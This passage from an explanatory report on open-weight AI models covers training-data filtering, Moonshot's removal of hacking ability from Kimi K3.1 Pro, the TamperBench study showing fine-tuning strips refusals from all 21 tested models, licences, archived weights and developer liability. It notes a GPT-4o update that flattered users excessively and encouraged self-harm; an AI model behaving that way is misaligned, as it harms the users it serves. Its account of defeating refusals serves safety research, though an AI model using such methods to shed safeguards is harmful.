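Filtering seems much less useful for protecting a model's character. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. They cite two earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts. A developer should therefore not expect filtering to stop hostile fine-tuning from making a model vicious, although it could reduce the amount of dangerous knowledge that model has.

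### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied the same idea to hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly three trillion weights announced in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that its model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version meant for open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

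Moonshot then measured how often several models could exploit real, recently disclosed flaws. Constantin reports these scores from the company's own test:

| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5 |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. Without the removal, it would have scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3. The removal reduced that lead by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

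Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it is close to ordinary programming. A model that understands how software works can often figure out how to break it. Casper and colleagues list filtering out capabilities closely tied to useful ones, including hacking, as an open problem. Moonshot's comparison does not show how quickly a modifier could restore the missing 9.5 points.

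Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Maier reports the company's claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months. That is a lenient standard for a developer that cannot withdraw its model once released. If every open-weight developer followed it, anyone could download capabilities that closed developers had been guarding a few months earlier.

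### Training that resists tampering

Filtering has to happen before or during training, but researchers have also proposed dozens of ways to make a finished model's refusals survive later changes. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had built-in defences, against nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning and direct changes to a model's activations.

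For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a general knowledge test, because a compliant model that has lost most of its knowledge is of little use to a criminal. They scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

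Developers of defences against harmful fine-tuning often report that their methods withstand thousands of training steps. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning more laborious.

Fine-tuning can also disable some defences by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the models trained on filtered data learned nothing more about dangerous biology. A factory that fine-tuned a model on its repair records could therefore disable a defence such as circuit breaking without knowing it, but would not teach the model the dangerous knowledge that filtering had kept out.

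These results make it hard to apply a legal test of whether a model's refusals were "reasonably robust" against fine-tuning, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's model bill. All 21 models would fail if the refusals must survive a serious attack, but if the developer only has to use the best available methods, it could pass with a defence that barely works. A court could learn more by asking whether the developer had let outsiders attack the model with methods they chose themselves, and what the developer did about the results.

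### Documentation, licences and the division of tasks

Developers can't do everything themselves. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* divides 15 tasks among original developers, modifiers, hosting sites and companies that build applications. It came out of a workshop that the non-profit held with GitHub in April 2024. The table shows how it assigns nine of the tasks, along with the state of the evidence.

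| Practice | Who should do it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Original developer, supported by modifiers | Good for knowledge in small models, mixed in large ones |
| Testing for misuse, including by fine-tuning | Original developer, supported by modifiers and application builders | One detailed published example |
| Safeguards that resist tampering | Original developer, supported by modifiers | Tested widely, with poor results |
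| Staged release | Original developer | In use, but with little measurement of its effect |
| Guidance on intended uses and known risks | Original developer, supported by modifiers | Only recommended |
| Licence limits on use | Original developer | Only recommended, with weak enforcement |
| Identifying marks in the weights | Original developer | Some working methods, but determined users may remove the marks |
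| Moderating uploaded models | Hosting site | Only recommended |
| Safety measures for a particular use | Modifier and application builder | Only recommended |

In the guidance, developers would describe a model's intended uses, limitations and ways to reduce misuse. This could help a careful modifier who doesn't know the model well, and it would record which risks the developer knew about.

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but Partnership on AI says that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce such terms, and that copies of an open model spread well beyond the developer's control. It also says strict terms may drive users towards models with fewer restrictions, which may be less safe. If a developer does find someone who broke the terms, the licence may give it a claim for breach, but that would not help anyone the model has injured.

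The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, developers should have safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they release the model. They should also protect the weights from theft until they publish them. Given the results of *TamperBench*, an open-weight developer would struggle to show that refusals alone were robust enough, and would have a better argument if it had also filtered the training data.

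### Keeping a tested copy of the original

The side-by-side test that Hacker and Holweg propose works only if testers have exactly the version the developer released. Wallace and colleagues, for example, tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while OpenAI used the release version for its model card, so the two sets of scores are not exactly comparable. In a lawsuit, each side could choose the scores that suited it.

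A developer can keep the released weights together with the code, the default system prompt, the test settings and the model's answers. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the weights on the day of release. The hash is a short string calculated from the weights file, and it changes if anyone alters even one number. A tester could then confirm years later that a copy was genuine. The tests should cover character as well as capability.

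The developer's copy could also harm its case by showing that the fault was there from the start. An independent body should therefore hold a copy too, in case the developer's goes missing when someone makes a claim. This practice is only a recommendation so far, since no court is known to have used such a copy to settle a dispute over a fine-tuned model.

### Whether testing counts against the developer

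In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI wrote that developers should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Someone injured by a modified version of gpt-oss could quote this as evidence that OpenAI foresaw the modification, and add that OpenAI's own researchers removed the model's refusals without much trouble.

For refusal removal, such a record would do little extra damage, because people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, as Casper and colleagues report. Developers have a stronger incentive to stay ignorant about less familiar changes. If a developer privately discovered that fine-tuning on a harmless-looking data set made its model violent, the test results might be the only proof that anyone had known.

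How a developer responds to its test results matters as much as whether it ran the tests. If it finds a serious danger and publishes the weights anyway, the tests should count against it. But if it finds little added risk, or fixes the problem before release, the tests are probably its best evidence of care. Testing is therefore riskiest for developers that would release the model whatever they found.

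Lawmakers could make ignorance much less advantageous to developers by requiring such tests for the most capable open-weight models. But Casper and colleagues warn that without common standards, developers may game the tests with superficial safeguards. The tests would work better if someone other than the developer chose the attacks.

### Liability and open release

A developer that gives weights away earns nothing from most of their users. Casper and colleagues report that people download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone. If OpenAI had to pay for harm from every derivative, it could hardly estimate the cost or insure against it. Its safest choice would be to keep its next model closed.

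The public would lose some benefits if developers made that choice. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a nearly state-of-the-art model. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, including neglected older systems. Non-profit developers would find the liability hardest to bear. One of them, EleutherAI, helped produce *Deep Ignorance* and published the models so that others could study them. Developers beyond the reach of the courts would probably keep releasing weights, and users might switch to their models.

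This is a strong argument against making developers liable for everything a derivative does. It is weaker against liability for carelessness, because a developer could limit that risk by filtering, testing and keeping records, at a cost it can estimate. There is also little evidence of how developers would respond. The EU's new product liability rules do not apply yet, so nobody can have observed their effect on open releases.

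Supporters of liability reply that published weights cannot be recalled. Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss with an April 2025 update to the closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done that for copies of gpt-oss on other people's computers. An open-weight developer has to find such mistakes before release, and the threat of liability gives it a reason to do so.

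Besides comparing a new model with existing ones, a developer would need a fixed limit, set in advance, above which it would not publish weights. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if each was only slightly more capable than the last. OpenAI's High level could serve as the limit, but Wallace and colleagues think that even small open models may eventually reach it.
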